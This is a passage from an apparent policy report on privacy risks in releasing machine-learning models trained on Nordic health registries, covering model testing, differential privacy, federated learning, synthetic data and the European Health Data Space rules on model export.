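For registry models, finding a lawful basis for use may be the hardest requirement to meet. In Denmark, section 10(2) rules out clinical use, so a clinic would need to rely on the new section 48 e. In Finland, nobody may use Statistics Finland's confidential data in administrative decisions about a person. If a model counts as such data, a welfare office could not use it to decide someone's benefits, however accurate it was.

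Kirsten would also have a right to ask the hospital what its model holds about her, but the hospital would have no way of looking it up. The theft of a laptop containing the weights could be a personal data breach, which the hospital would normally have to report within 72 hours. Sending the weights to a colleague in Boston would fall under the rules on transfers outside Europe.

If the model is anonymous, none of this applies to the model itself, and its developers can put it on a public website and do nothing further. This gives them a strong incentive to conclude that it is anonymous. A model can also stop being anonymous, because under the draft guidelines data become personal again if better techniques make re-identification likely enough. For example, a hospital could download an anonymous model in 2027 and find in 2031 that the model holds personal health data on millions of people.

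### Testing before release

SACRO-ML is a set of free tools, developed by British researchers, for checking models before they leave a secure environment. Before training, the tools check whether the type of model and its settings are risky. Some simple methods store actual training records in the finished model. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, makes predictions by looking up similar people, so exporting the model also exports the training records. A decision tree is safer if its settings require a minimum number of people in each final branch.

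Requiring a minimum number of people in each final branch of a decision tree applies the old rule for table cells, since each branch also has a count. This makes boosted trees, which won the Dutch contest, a little easier to check than transformers. But a boosted model has many overlapping trees, so even if each branch contained 50 people, someone who compared branches from different trees could still isolate one of them, much as two tables that are harmless separately can together reveal a single archive clerk.

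After training, SACRO-ML attacks the model and reports how well the attacks worked. Brännvall and colleagues see the main weakness in current practice as the difficulty of interpreting a failed attack, since the model may be safe or the attack may have been too weak to find anything. The Board asks developers to document their tests but does not explain how to tell these cases apart. Laboratories that measure poisons in drinking water have to know the smallest amount their method can detect. Brännvall and colleagues want privacy tests to have a known detection limit too, along with estimates of bias and uncertainty. RISE helps to develop such tests and so has an interest in their use, but the argument is sound.

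The arithmetic shows how little a failed attack can prove. Suppose that an office tests $n$ randomly chosen people from a training set and finds nobody exposed. Even if the attack never misses an exposed person, the share $p$ who are exposed could be as high as the value that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence. With 10,000 people tested, that is 0.03%. In life2vec's training group of 2,276,460, about 680 people could be exposed without the test finding any of them.

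Testing more people helps only up to a point. If the model has memorised one person, the office must test 95% of the group, or 2.16 million people, to have a 95% chance of including that person. An attack that wrongly flags one person in a thousand would then produce about 2,160 false alarms, and the office could not tell the real case from the false ones. Current tests can show that a model has not memorised large numbers of people, but not that it has memorised no one, which is close to what the Board requires.

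An office could measure how well its test detects whose records were used in training. It could write records for 1,000 invented people, add a random 500 of them to the training data, and check whether the test can distinguish those 500 from the rest. Researchers call such planted records canaries. If the test finds 300 of the 500 with hardly any false alarms, its failure to find real people is some evidence that they are hard to detect. If it finds only five, the office needs a better test. The invented records must be as unusual as those of the most exposed real people, because a test that works on bus drivers in Aarhus with two children may not work on the only person in the country with a particular metabolic disease.

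Brännvall and colleagues also want the report to include results for the most vulnerable records, and the tester to be independent of the decision to release. Nordic offices would need to take some care over this independence. Statistics Denmark helped to develop life2vec, so a different unit or another office should test any version that might be released.

Most developers eventually delete their training data, after which nobody can repeat the comparison between $A(D)$ and $A(D')$. A registry office keeps the underlying records anyway, so if it notes exactly which people and which version of the data a team used, it can rebuild the training set years later and try a new attack on the old model.

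### Four ways to share a model

Testing every model to this standard would be wasteful. Brännvall and colleagues suggest examining the documentation first and testing more thoroughly where the risk is higher. The Swedish hip-fracture model with 35 predictors is little more than a regression table and could probably be released after an ordinary check. For a foundation model, how much evidence an office needs depends heavily on where the model is going.

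| Option | Who can use the model | What can leak | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | Only the team that trained it | The results the team publishes | The team, and the office that checks its results |
| Use inside the environment | Other approved researchers | What users see on screen, and the results they export | The office and the users' institutions |
| Controlled query service | Whoever the operator admits, such as doctors | The answers, which users can keep and combine | The operator |
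| Release the weights after testing | Anyone who gets a copy | Whatever any present or future attack can recover | Whoever releases them, and every recipient if the model is not anonymous |

Never releasing a model is safest for the people whose data it was trained on, but then nobody outside the team can check whether it works. The team may also be able to use the model for only a few years. Statistics Finland, for example, grants permits for at most five years at a time, and researchers lose access to the system when the permit ends.

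Allowing people to use a model inside the environment opens it to outside scrutiny with very little loss of safety. Approved users there may already be able to read individual records, so they seldom learn much from a model that they could not have looked up. Life2vec works this way, and a British report for the research programme DARE UK, published by Dementias Platform UK, recommends the approach more generally. The report lists three reasons why researchers want to export models: to publish them so that others can reproduce the work, to train them further on outside data, and to use them in clinics. It argues that none of these necessarily requires export. This is convincing for publication, since other researchers can apply to use the model just as they apply for derived data, but much less convincing for clinics, unless doctors can at least send queries to the model inside the environment.

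A query service lets the operator check who is asking, limit the number of queries, return only a risk category instead of exact probabilities, and switch the service off. These limits protect well against someone who wants to copy the whole model or extract thousands of records, but less well against someone targeting one person. Kirsten's former husband, if he worked at a clinic, might need only two queries, one with a psychiatric diagnosis in her record and one without. He would find the answers hard to interpret because he has no second model trained without her, but he could keep them until somebody published a better method. Brännvall and colleagues add that users can get around query limits by spreading their questions over many accounts, and that some attacks work even when the service returns only labels.

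A service also needs data about each patient. A doctor can send in Kirsten's diagnoses but doesn't know her income, her employer's size or her former addresses. A model that relies on those would perform worse in the clinic unless the service fetched them from the registries, and then every doctor's query about her would draw on her tax records. Clinical models should probably learn only from information that clinicians will have.

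According to CNIL, the provider of a model that is not anonymous can put it inside a system with strong protection against extraction, and use of that system may then fall outside the GDPR. The provider must always test the whole system with attacks and should give users enough documentation to verify that their use is outside the GDPR. The model itself would still be personal data for the provider.

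Developers can't recall a model's weights after releasing them. They can test the model beforehand against a stronger attacker than they expect, but Brännvall and colleagues point out that this margin covers an attacker with more information or computers and may not cover a better attack. For a large model trained on nearly everyone in a country, no attack test yet described can justify publishing the weights, because too many of the people in the data are unique and they can't leave the population if the assessment proves wrong. A mathematical guarantee built into the training would be better evidence, though it would make the model somewhat less accurate.

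Refusing to publish a model may leave hospitals and companies without a useful tool. This loss may be smaller than it looks, because a country can sometimes import a model trained on people who agreed to take part, as the Danish test of Delphi-2M suggests.

The Finnish expert group suggested moving a model from one closed environment to another, which is a reasonable compromise for a hospital that has to run the model locally. This works only if the office can find every copy, and UK Biobank's contracts did not ensure that.

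## Technical methods that limit exposure

Tests on a finished model cannot prove that it has memorised no one's records, but developers can limit memorisation during training. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise to the training process, and it mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any one person's record can affect the model. Officials and researchers also propose federated learning, which trains the model without moving the records from where they are held, and synthetic data, which replaces real records with invented ones. Both are useful, but neither limits what a model retains about an individual unless developers also add differential privacy.

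### How differential privacy works

A training process is differentially private if changing any one person's data would barely change how likely each possible result is. Let $D$ be the training data, $D'$ the same data with one person's records changed, and $M$ the training process. Training involves random choices, so $M$ can end in many different models. For every set $A$ of possible models, the definition requires

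$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in A] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The term $\delta$ allows a small chance that the limit fails. Developers have to keep $\delta$ far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of people in the data, because a process that published one randomly chosen person's record would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$.

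To train a neural network this way, developers change how the computer adjusts the weights. In each round, the computer:

1. Draws a random batch of $B$ people.
2. Works out each person's gradient $g_i$ separately. This is the list of numbers that shows how the loss on that person's records would change with each weight.
3. Clips each gradient, meaning that it shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$.
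4. Adds up the clipped gradients $\tilde{g}_i$, adds random noise $z$ in proportion to $C$, and moves the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i \tilde{g}_i + z\right)$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the clipping limit is 1, and Kirsten's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. Clipping scales it down to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Without clipping, a person with a very unusual record could change the weights so much that the added noise would not hide their influence. A program called a privacy accountant adds up how much each round could have revealed, and the team stops training when the total reaches the chosen $\varepsilon$.

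Differential privacy reduces a model's accuracy less when the dataset is larger. Developers can use larger batches, which spread the same noise over more people. In this respect, the method suits a national registry better than a single hospital.

### What a given epsilon allows

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that Kirsten's record contains a psychiatric diagnosis. Leaving $\delta$ aside, seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the insurer's belief can rise to

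$$\frac{0.01\,e}{0.01\,e + 0.99} \approx 2.7\%$$

The last column of the table shows the same limit for a former husband who already thinks the chance is 50%.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 36% | 98% |
| 6 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.97% |

In differential privacy, a privacy budget (epsilon) of 1 guarantees meaningful protection for each person in the registry, while a budget of 8 guarantees very little. The budget sets an upper limit on how much more an attacker could learn about a person because their record was included, and an actual attacker may learn far less.

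The starting belief also has to include whatever the insurer could have inferred about Kirsten from other people's records, because differential privacy does not prevent those inferences.

Privacy loss adds up when a team releases several models trained on the same people. A team that retrained its model every year with $\varepsilon = 1$ and released each version would reach a total $\varepsilon$ of up to 8 after eight years. Kirsten's torn muscle from 2012 would be in the training data for every version. A permit should therefore set a privacy budget for the whole project instead of for each model.

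The University of Helsinki's *How to ensure anonymity of AI systems?* states that Finnish law requires AI systems developed from health data to be anonymous, and that the university's researchers have shown how to train "provably anonymous" systems with differential privacy. The proof is sound, but it establishes only a limit on exposure. The permit authority still has to judge whether a limit of 2.7% or 97% legally amounts to anonymity.

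### Records, people and households

The guarantee covers whatever unit the developers choose to protect. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) distinguishes protection for one patient, which covers all of that patient's records, from protection for a whole institution, which usually reduces accuracy more. Many developers protect only individual records. If a patient has had 20 heart traces, record-level protection hides each trace but not what all 20 have in common.

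The best evidence on this choice comes from Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), who studied a harm that can occur without an attacker in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*. They suspected that a model trained on records from when a patient was healthy might predict that the same patient is healthy later. To test this, they trained 200 models, each on the older records of a random half of a patient group. For each patient's later records, they then compared the predictions of models that had trained on that patient with those of models that had not.

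For some records, the average predicted probability of a condition differed by more than 70 percentage points. The effect sometimes lasted over 25 years in one collection of heart traces from 1.8 million patients. In a simulated deployment, when patients returned with a condition they had not had before, models trained on their data missed it more often, though the number of extra missed diagnoses was modest.

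A clinic could avoid the problem by not using a model on patients whose data was used to train it. With a national model, this would exclude nearly every patient, so Finland's FINe-Health project has a medical reason as well as a legal one to limit memorisation.

Differential privacy reduced the effect, but the reduction depended heavily on whether it protected individual records or whole patients. Many predictions still changed under record-level protection, even at $\varepsilon = 1$, whereas Knolle and colleagues found at most two affected later records under patient-level protection at any $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 1,000. An $\varepsilon$ of 1,000 guarantees nothing, so the noise evidently protects people much better in practice than the theoretical bound suggests. Some of the improvement may have come from discarding data, since the team obtained patient-level protection by keeping only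 one record per patient.

A life-course model has an advantage here because each person's whole life is one sequence, so clipping one gradient per sequence protects the person and not just a single event. This no longer holds when sequences include relatives' events. Suppose Kirsten's psychiatric admission appears in her own sequence and also, as a family event, in those of her partner and two children. Changing that fact changes four sequences, so the privacy budget for it is up to $4\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the insurer's belief could rise to 36% instead of 2.7%, and at $\varepsilon = 2$ it could rise to 97%.

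Relatives weaken the protection even if nobody copies events between sequences. They share addresses and genes, so a hereditary disease in three of Kirsten's relatives is evidence about her. Knolle and colleagues warn that both family similarities and duplicate entries for one patient undermine the assumption that each protected unit is independent.

Developers could protect whole households by clipping each household's combined gradient, which would reduce accuracy further. But it isn't obvious where a family ends. The links in FinRegistry join the entire population into one tree, and developers can't train a model while hiding the entire population's influence. They would lose less accuracy by leaving relatives' health events out of the sequences, or at least by capping how many sequences one person's events can appear in.

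### How much accuracy it costs

The losses can be large. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) compares ways of training models to assign diagnosis codes to clinical text. The scores are F1, the combination of precision and recall also used in the Dutch birth contest.

| Training method | $\varepsilon$ | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | – | 0.52 |
| Small model trained with noise | 2 | 0.26 |
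| Small model trained with noise | 4 | 0.28 |
| Small model trained with noise | 6 | 0.30 |
| Distillation, in which one model learns from another | 6 | about 0.33 |
| Training on synthetic text made with differential privacy | all budgets tested | about 0.22 |

The best of these methods kept 63% of the original performance with a privacy budget of 6. By the earlier calculation, that budget would let the insurer's confidence rise from 1% to 80%. This trade-off would be unacceptable for a coding assistant. Registries may do better because they include far more people to average the noise over.

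The apparent loss also depends on the measure. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) reports that noise left the AUC for predicting deaths almost unchanged but clearly lowered F1 and average precision. The AUC depends on how the model ranks all patients, most of whom survive, while F1 and average precision depend on whether the few patients it flags are the ones who die, which is usually what a hospital wants to know. A permit office that saw only the AUC would conclude that protecting privacy had almost no effect on performance. Training also took several times longer, a serious drawback in secure environments with few graphics processors.

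Knolle and colleagues had to shrink their ECG model from 14 million weights to 1.9 million to make private training feasible. Its accuracy on new patients fell as the privacy protection got stronger, although they think their figures overstate the loss because they had discarded so many records.

Small groups probably lose the most. Suppose the noise is as large as the combined contributions of 100 people:

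| People who share a pattern | Size of the noise relative to the pattern |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.2% |
| 600 (a disease that affects one Dane in 10,000) | 17% |
| 50 | 200% |

Clipping makes this worse because a model usually predicts unusual patients badly, so their gradients are long and get shortened the most. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* recommends publishing results for each subgroup and site along with the privacy budget, because a single average can hide losses in particular subgroups or sites. There is little direct evidence of how large these losses are in health records. Knolle and colleagues, for instance, did not compare subgroups.

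The strongest reason to request everyone's records is to learn about rare diseases, but a model trained with noise to protect privacy learns these worst. If the noise hides most of what 600 patients with a rare disease have in common, the applicant loses the main argument for requesting the full registry instead of a sample. Before approving the full extract, an office could reasonably ask how accurate the model is on rare diseases when trained with the noise.

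### Federated learning

In federated learning, a coordinator sends the same starting model to several sites. Each site trains it on its own records and sends back the changed weights. The coordinator averages them, giving more influence to sites with more people, and sends the new model out for another round:

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of people at site $k$ and $n$ is the total. If a Danish site with 4,000 patients returns a weight of 0.50 and a Norwegian site with 1,000 returns 0.40, the new weight is 0.48, computed without sending any patient's row across the border.

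Federated learning can spare researchers from pooling records across countries, which is valuable for rare diseases. A disease with 600 patients in Denmark would have about 2,700 in the five Nordic countries together. Federated learning does not replace linkage within a country, because in its usual form each site must hold complete records on different people. Within one country, a person's hospital visits and income may be in two different registries.

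The updates can give away the records they came from. In logistic regression, the gradient for one patient is $(p - y)x_j$ for each fact $x_j$ and $(p - y)$ for the constant term, where $p$ is the predicted risk and $y$ is 1 or 0 for what happened. Suppose a site computes an update from Kirsten's record alone, with a predicted risk of 0.2, and she survived. The constant's gradient is 0.2, and the gradient for age is 10.2. Anyone who sees both can divide:

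$$\frac{10.2}{0.2} = 51$$

The result is her age, and the same division recovers every other fact in her record. Real updates combine data from many patients, which makes individual records much harder to recover, but a small hospital's update may cover only a few.

Secure aggregation addresses this by letting the coordinator see only the sum of the updates. The Danish site might add a secret random number that the Norwegian site subtracts, so the two cancel. With only two sites, however, either one can subtract its own update from the total and find the other's. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* points out that hiding the updates, however well, does not limit what the released model reveals. A federated model can memorise Kirsten's data just as a centrally trained one can.

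Sites can add differential privacy to the training, but the strength of the guarantee again depends on the unit it protects. In the mortality benchmark, protecting each training example gave privacy budgets from single digits to the low double digits. Clipping and adding noise to each site's whole update gave budgets of 100,000 to a million, which are useless as guarantees. A network of two or three countries could hardly do better with this second method, because it would have to hide whether a whole country, such as Denmark, took part.

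Nordic governments have only begun to consider these tools. *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), a report by the Swedish inquiry Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, describes public authorities' use of modern privacy techniques as limited. It recommends that the Tax Agency run shared services, starting with secure multiparty computation, which lets offices calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. It also proposes a government assignment to explore differential privacy in health care.

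### Two Nordic trials

A consortium with sites in Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Estonia has built a working federated network. *Implementing a Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network* (Chomutare, Babic and colleagues, 2024) describes its first experiments, in which six sites trained a model to find medical terms in text. After 20 rounds, the model had an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.97 in a simulation by other researchers. Splitting the data unevenly between sites, with up to 90% at one and 10% at the other, made no difference.

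The sites used a public collection of texts because they wanted to test the technology before using it on patients' records. The experiments show that the connections work, but not whether the method would work on hospital records that differ across five countries, or what the model would leak about a patient.

Federated learning removes the need to send data abroad, but a project still has to win approval in every country. In the network that Chomutare and colleagues describe, each member had to get its own national permits, and all were jointly responsible for the network under the GDPR. Every site needed a graphics processor and someone who fully understood the code the site was about to run. The team spent much of the early period on problems such as firewalls, and it reports that its funding was not nearly enough.

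In 2026, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues tried federated learning on actual registry data in *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*. They converted Danish and Norwegian data to a common format, then trained a logistic regression on both datasets, without merging them, to predict who would die within a year of surgery.

| Model | AUC on Danish patients | AUC on Norwegian patients |
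|---|---|---|
| Federated | 0.805 | 0.791 |
| Danish data only | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Norwegian data only | 0.784 | 0.802 |

The poster's figures barely support its title's claim that federated learning "improves generalizability". The federated model did no better than the Danish model in either country, and each country's own model scored highest on that country's patients, though the Norwegian differences are well within the margin of error. Norway could have got the same result as the joint training by importing the Danish model.

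The method still did respectably, since Denmark lost almost no accuracy by training without merging the data. But either country has enough patients to predict one-year mortality after a common cancer operation, so a rare cancer would better test whether the extra work is worthwhile. The team also ran the system on a local network segment, which avoids most of the firewall trouble that the Nordic-Baltic consortium had.

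### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records that resemble real ones. To make them, developers train a generator on real records and then draw new records from it. A generator of life histories works one event at a time:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_m) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots P(x_m \mid x_1, \dots, x_{m-1})$$

A synthetic data generator might first draw a woman born in 1961, then a job from the jobs such women have, then an injury from the injuries that women with that job have. If the generator is good, a thousand invented women will have about the right number of torn muscles, and none of them will be a real person in the registry.

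However, the generator is also a trained model and can memorise its training data. The risk grows with each event it generates, because after a handful of events, only one person in the training data may match the sequence so far. That person's life is then the only example of what happens next, and if the generator has memorised it, the output will be a real person's record labelled "synthetic". Knolle and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Carlini, Hayes and others on extracting training images from image generators.

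Developers can train a generator of synthetic records with differential privacy, and its output then has the same privacy guarantee. In the diagnosis-coding study, this was the least accurate option, and its score stayed near 0.22 however large the privacy budget was. Synthetic records made this way are a poor substitute for real ones in training a good model.

Synthetic records may work better for other tasks, such as writing and testing programs. *What Are the Useful Characteristics of Synthetic Data?* (Oliver, 2026) reports interviews with 19 researchers who had used secure administrative or health data. They saw uses for synthetic data in planning studies, teaching and collaboration, but were unsure how useful it would be and found too little information about it. A doctoral student in Aarhus could write and test a program on synthetic records while waiting for a permit, then run it on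 the real ones inside the secure environment. For this purpose, the synthetic records need only the right columns and codes. They can be very safe because they do not have to preserve rare combinations of events.

### The Norwegian proposal

In June 2026, a council that advises the Norwegian government on which data to share proposed making synthetic versions of Norwegians' health data available to companies, civil society and researchers, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Regjeringen vil dele renset versjon av nordmenns helsedata*. The council reasons that developers can analyse the patterns in real test results or X-ray images and generate new data with the same patterns but no personal information. Companies could then work with the synthetic data without access to anyone's record.

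Karianne Tung, the digitalisation minister, supported the idea on condition that it protects privacy. Jan Christian Vestre, the health minister, also welcomed it, arguing that data are crucial to research and development if Norway wants the world's best health services.

Synthetic records are safe only if they are not copies of real records, and somebody has to test that they are not. A copy of Kirsten's record without her name would merely be pseudonymised. Tung's description of synthetic data as essentially a copy with the personal information cleaned away is therefore misleading, and people might judge the proposal by it.

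Teknisk Ukeblad quotes only supporters, but specialists elsewhere are more cautious. *Six steps to achieving trustworthy synthetic data in healthcare* (2026) calls making such data reliable, safe and fit for purpose "a key challenge". DNV, a Norwegian company that took part in the Nordic-Baltic network, published it the same month, though not in response to the council. The law is also unsettled on whether synthetic data count as personal data. *Navigating the Grey Zone*, from the European synthetic health data project SYNTHIA, introduces research on this question by two DNV staff.

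The council's instructions, in Regjeringen's *Mandat for Dataprioriteringsrådet*, require its recommendations to assess consequences for security and privacy. For this proposal, a useful assessment would state who trains the generator, with what privacy budget, and how well an independent tester could detect planted records in its output. It would also separate the intended uses, because sharing crude invented records so that companies can test their software carries little risk, while sharing records faithful enough to discover new facts about a rare disease carries much more. Norway cannot get those more faithful records back once companies have downloaded them.

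### Choosing a method

The three methods solve different problems, so a project can combine them if it accepts the drawbacks of each. For example, a team training a rare-disease model on registries from several Nordic countries could use federated learning to avoid pooling records, differential privacy to limit memorisation, and synthetic records to debug the code.

| Method | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed | Main costs |
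|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Memorisation of any one person's data, up to the limit that $\varepsilon$ sets | Guesses from general patterns, and facts that relatives' records repeat | Lower accuracy, probably worst for small groups, and several times more computing |
| Federated learning | Risks from moving records or pooling them in one place | Whatever the updates and the final model reveal | Staff, hardware and permits at every site, and a common data format |
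| Synthetic data | Users reading real records, if the generator has not memorised them | Real records that the generator reproduces, and guesses from general patterns | Loss of detail, especially about rare cases, and thorough testing of the generator |

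## The European Health Data Space

Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which sets up the European Health Data Space (EHDS), creates a common EU procedure for accessing health records. From March 2029, a team that wants to train a model on these records will be able to apply through this procedure, and an official will have to approve the model before it leaves the secure environment. According to the European Parliament's *European Health Data Space*, the law aims to give people better access to their own health data across borders and to open the same data to research, policy and other secondary uses.

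The rules take effect in stages, as BDO's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* (2025) and a flyer from the Portuguese health ministry's digital agency, SPMS (2025), explain.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| 26 March 2027 | It applies in general, and countries must have named the bodies that will grant access |
| 26 March 2029 | Holders must share most kinds of health data for secondary use |
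| 26 March 2031 | The duty extends to further kinds, including genetic data and data on social and economic influences on health |

Nobody has yet obtained data this way. The 2024 legal analysis *Anonymisation, pseudonymisation and secure processing environments relating to the secondary use* calls the mechanism "untested" and several of its concepts "ambiguously defined".

### From catalogue to download

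Suppose a team in Aarhus wants to train a disease model on Danish and Finnish hospital records. Under the regulation, it would go through these steps:

1. **Catalogue.** Each data holder, such as a hospital or a registry, describes its datasets to a national health data access body, which publishes the descriptions. The holder checks them at least once a year.
2. **Application.** The team states its purpose, the expected benefit, the data and computing power it needs, and its safeguards. It must also explain why anonymous data would not do. One application covers both countries.
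3. **Permit.** Each country's access body decides about its own data within three months, or six if the case is complex. It may recognise the other body's permit but does not have to.
4. **Delivery.** The holders have three months to hand over the data, or six in justified cases. The access body then has two months to make the data available.
5. **Analysis.** Only the people named in the permit may work with the data, in a secure processing environment. A permit lasts up to ten years, and the body can extend it once by up to ten more.
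6. **Download.** The access body reviews whatever the team wants to take out and lets only non-personal data leave.

The normal deadlines allow eight months between a complete application and first access to the data. With all extensions, the total is 14 months, and the access body can set a longer delivery time for a difficult dataset.

Health data access bodies must publish applications, permits and refusals, so a member of the public could look up who was training models on Danish hospital records and why. These bodies can fine a user who extracts personal data or tries to identify someone up to €20 million, or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is more. Danish authorities now rely mainly on suspending access, which does little to deter a company that already has what it needs.

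### Training becomes a named purpose

Article 53 lists the purposes for which an access body may grant access. One is scientific research related to health or care, which includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", for example in AI systems and medical devices. The same provision also covers development and innovation for products and services. This would be a large change for Finland, whose 2019 act as passed offered only aggregate statistics for development and innovation.

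A team would therefore no longer have to present its model as an experiment to qualify. It would still have to show that the research contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and that it aims to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. FINe-Health should meet this condition easily, but a model that predicts who will move to another municipality would not. Most of the uses researchers have tried for life2vec, other than predicting deaths, would also fail.

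Article 66 requires access bodies to limit data to what is necessary for the purpose in the application, so officials still face the difficulty of deciding how much data a foundation model needs. The most detailed advice comes from TEHDAS2, a joint project of European health authorities and research institutes that prepares for the regulation. In *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on data minimisation, pseudonymisation, anonymisation*, Brinkmann, Augello and colleagues (2026) state that machine learning does not relax the requirement, and they suggest that staged access may help. This could mean giving a team a sample first, and more data only if its results justify it. However, they list the choice of variables for machine learning among the unsolved problems.

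One of their examples suggests a way to make life sequences less recognisable. For a study of kidney transplants, the access body would replace each date with a month or with the number of days before or after the transplant. A life-course model could similarly count days from a person's own first record. This would keep the order of events and the time between them. Someone who remembered only that Kirsten was in hospital in May 2012 could no longer search for that month. But the model could not learn about anything tied to the calendar, such as a pandemic or a recession.

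### Prohibited uses

Article 54 bars users from processing the data to make decisions that harm a person or group, if the decisions have legal, social or economic effects or are similarly serious. It specifically rules out using the data to decide on job offers, to exclude people from insurance or credit, or to change their premiums or loan conditions. It also prohibits using the data for marketing or to develop harmful products such as illicit drugs or weapons.

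These prohibitions address the fear that an insurer will use registry data against the people in it. They also protect groups, which matters because a model can disadvantage people who share a pattern without revealing anyone's record. However, Article 54 covers data obtained through a permit or a data request. If a university trained a model, had it approved as anonymous and put it on a website, an insurer could download it without applying for data. Article 54 probably would not stop the insurer from using the model to set premiums. Since permits can include specific conditions, an access body could reduce this risk by requiring a licence that repeats the prohibitions, but it would then have to find out who was breaking the licence.

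### The opt-out

Article 71 lets people opt out of the secondary use of their health data at any time without giving a reason, and reverse that decision later. This is a gain for Danes and Finns, who currently have no unconditional right to refuse.

The right to opt out applies only to permits that an access body approves after the person has opted out. Suppose an access body issued a team a ten-year permit on 1 June 2029 and Kirsten opted out the next day. The team could keep training models on her records until 2039, or until 2049 if the body extended the permit. This spares developers from removing someone's data from a finished model, which they can hardly do anyway. But it also lets them train new versions on her records for years after she has refused, although leaving her out of the next version would be easy. Access bodies could require each new version to exclude everyone who had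 opted out by then.

Countries may also create an exception to the opt-out for public bodies with public health tasks, and for others that carry out those tasks for them. The exception can cover statistics, policymaking and "scientific research for important reasons of public interest", if the applicant cannot get the data in time by other means. A national health institute could argue that a model of rare diseases needs data on everyone, including people who opted out. That argument is strongest where a few missing patients would ruin the result, but a model is also most likely to expose those patients.

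The opt-out has two further practical limits. First, a data holder that no longer needs to know whose records it has does not have to keep identifying information just to honour an opt-out, so an office that has destroyed its pseudonymisation key may be unable to remove anyone's records. Brinkmann and colleagues discourage irreversible pseudonymisation partly for this reason. Second, the opt-out covers only secondary use under the regulation. Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *D7.1 Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* that the EHDS does not replace existing ways of getting data, which keep their own rules. Unless Denmark extended the opt-out to its national route, Kirsten could opt out under the EHDS and her data could still be used to train a model under section 10 of the Data Protection Act.

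### Taking a model out

Article 73 requires access bodies to review every download request so that users can take out only "non-personal electronic health data". Denmark and Sweden, which let users export most files before anyone checks them, would have to change that practice for projects with an EHDS permit. Finland's Kapseli already works largely as the article requires.

Some of the specialists preparing the system doubt that this is feasible. Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2026), in *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies*, write that checking all output from open-ended research "can be extremely difficult", because an access body would need experts in every field of health research. They would prefer to train researchers, give them automated feedback and keep a copy of every export in case doubts arise later. This is sensible for tables, and close to what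 Denmark does, but it is a poor substitute for checking a trained model before export, because nobody can recall the exported copy.

Brinkmann and colleagues give the access body final responsibility for ensuring that an exported model does not leak personal information. They accept that large models are hard to assess directly. When an assessment is not feasible, they say, developers should train on anonymised data or use methods that limit what the model can retain, in particular differential privacy. Anonymised life sequences are nearly useless for training, so a team with a large life-course model would in practice need differential privacy unless the model stayed inside the secure environment and produced only aggregated results.

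This is good advice, but it does not include a privacy budget. Brinkmann and colleagues doubt that a single value of $\varepsilon$ could suit every case. They suggest ranges that depend on the data and the use, but these have not yet been agreed. Until they are, a team could train with $\varepsilon = 8$, which guarantees very little privacy, and truthfully report that it had used differential privacy. Practice varies just as much for simpler measures. When Brinkmann and colleagues asked access bodies for the smallest group size $k$ they accept, the answers ranged from 3 to 100.

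The advice on testing has a similar weakness. Brinkmann and colleagues consider simulated attacks more informative than checks that only measure how closely outputs resemble real records. But they expect these simulations to be infeasible in most EHDS cases, and would let access bodies relax the assessment when developers have used differential privacy. Relaxing it makes sense when $\varepsilon = 1$ and the guarantee covers all of a patient's records, but much less sense when $\varepsilon$ is large or the guarantee covers only single records.

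Another worked example is the export of an AI model that detects features in tissue images. Before training, the data holder and the access body remove rare diagnoses. The developers then assess whether the model could reveal who was in the data or reproduce source images. The access body decides whether to allow the export based on their documentation, but it can ask for more tests. Removing rare diagnoses protects people effectively, but it would also remove the main reason for training a national disease model on everyone's records. The procedure also relies heavily on applicants to report problems with their own model.

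Neither the guideline nor the technical specification is legally binding, as both state. They also differ in emphasis from the earlier user guide, in which Schlünder and colleagues write that users may export only "anonymised, aggregate results". Read strictly, that would prevent them from exporting model weights. The regulation's wording is broader because it treats statistics as only one kind of non-personal data. The European Commission must adopt binding technical requirements for secure environments by 26 March 2027, and it would help if these stated what evidence an access body needs before it releases a model.

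### When a model is not anonymous

The regulation does not clearly provide for a model that is useful but may still hold personal data. Such a model cannot leave the secure processing environment, where only the people named in the permit can use it. The project's health data must be deleted from the environment within six months after the permit expires, and if the model counts as personal health data, it would presumably have to be deleted too. Other researchers could use the model only if the access body treated it as a separate dataset. A service that answered doctors' queries would fit the procedure badly, because the doctors would not be on the permit and each answer would concern an identified patient.

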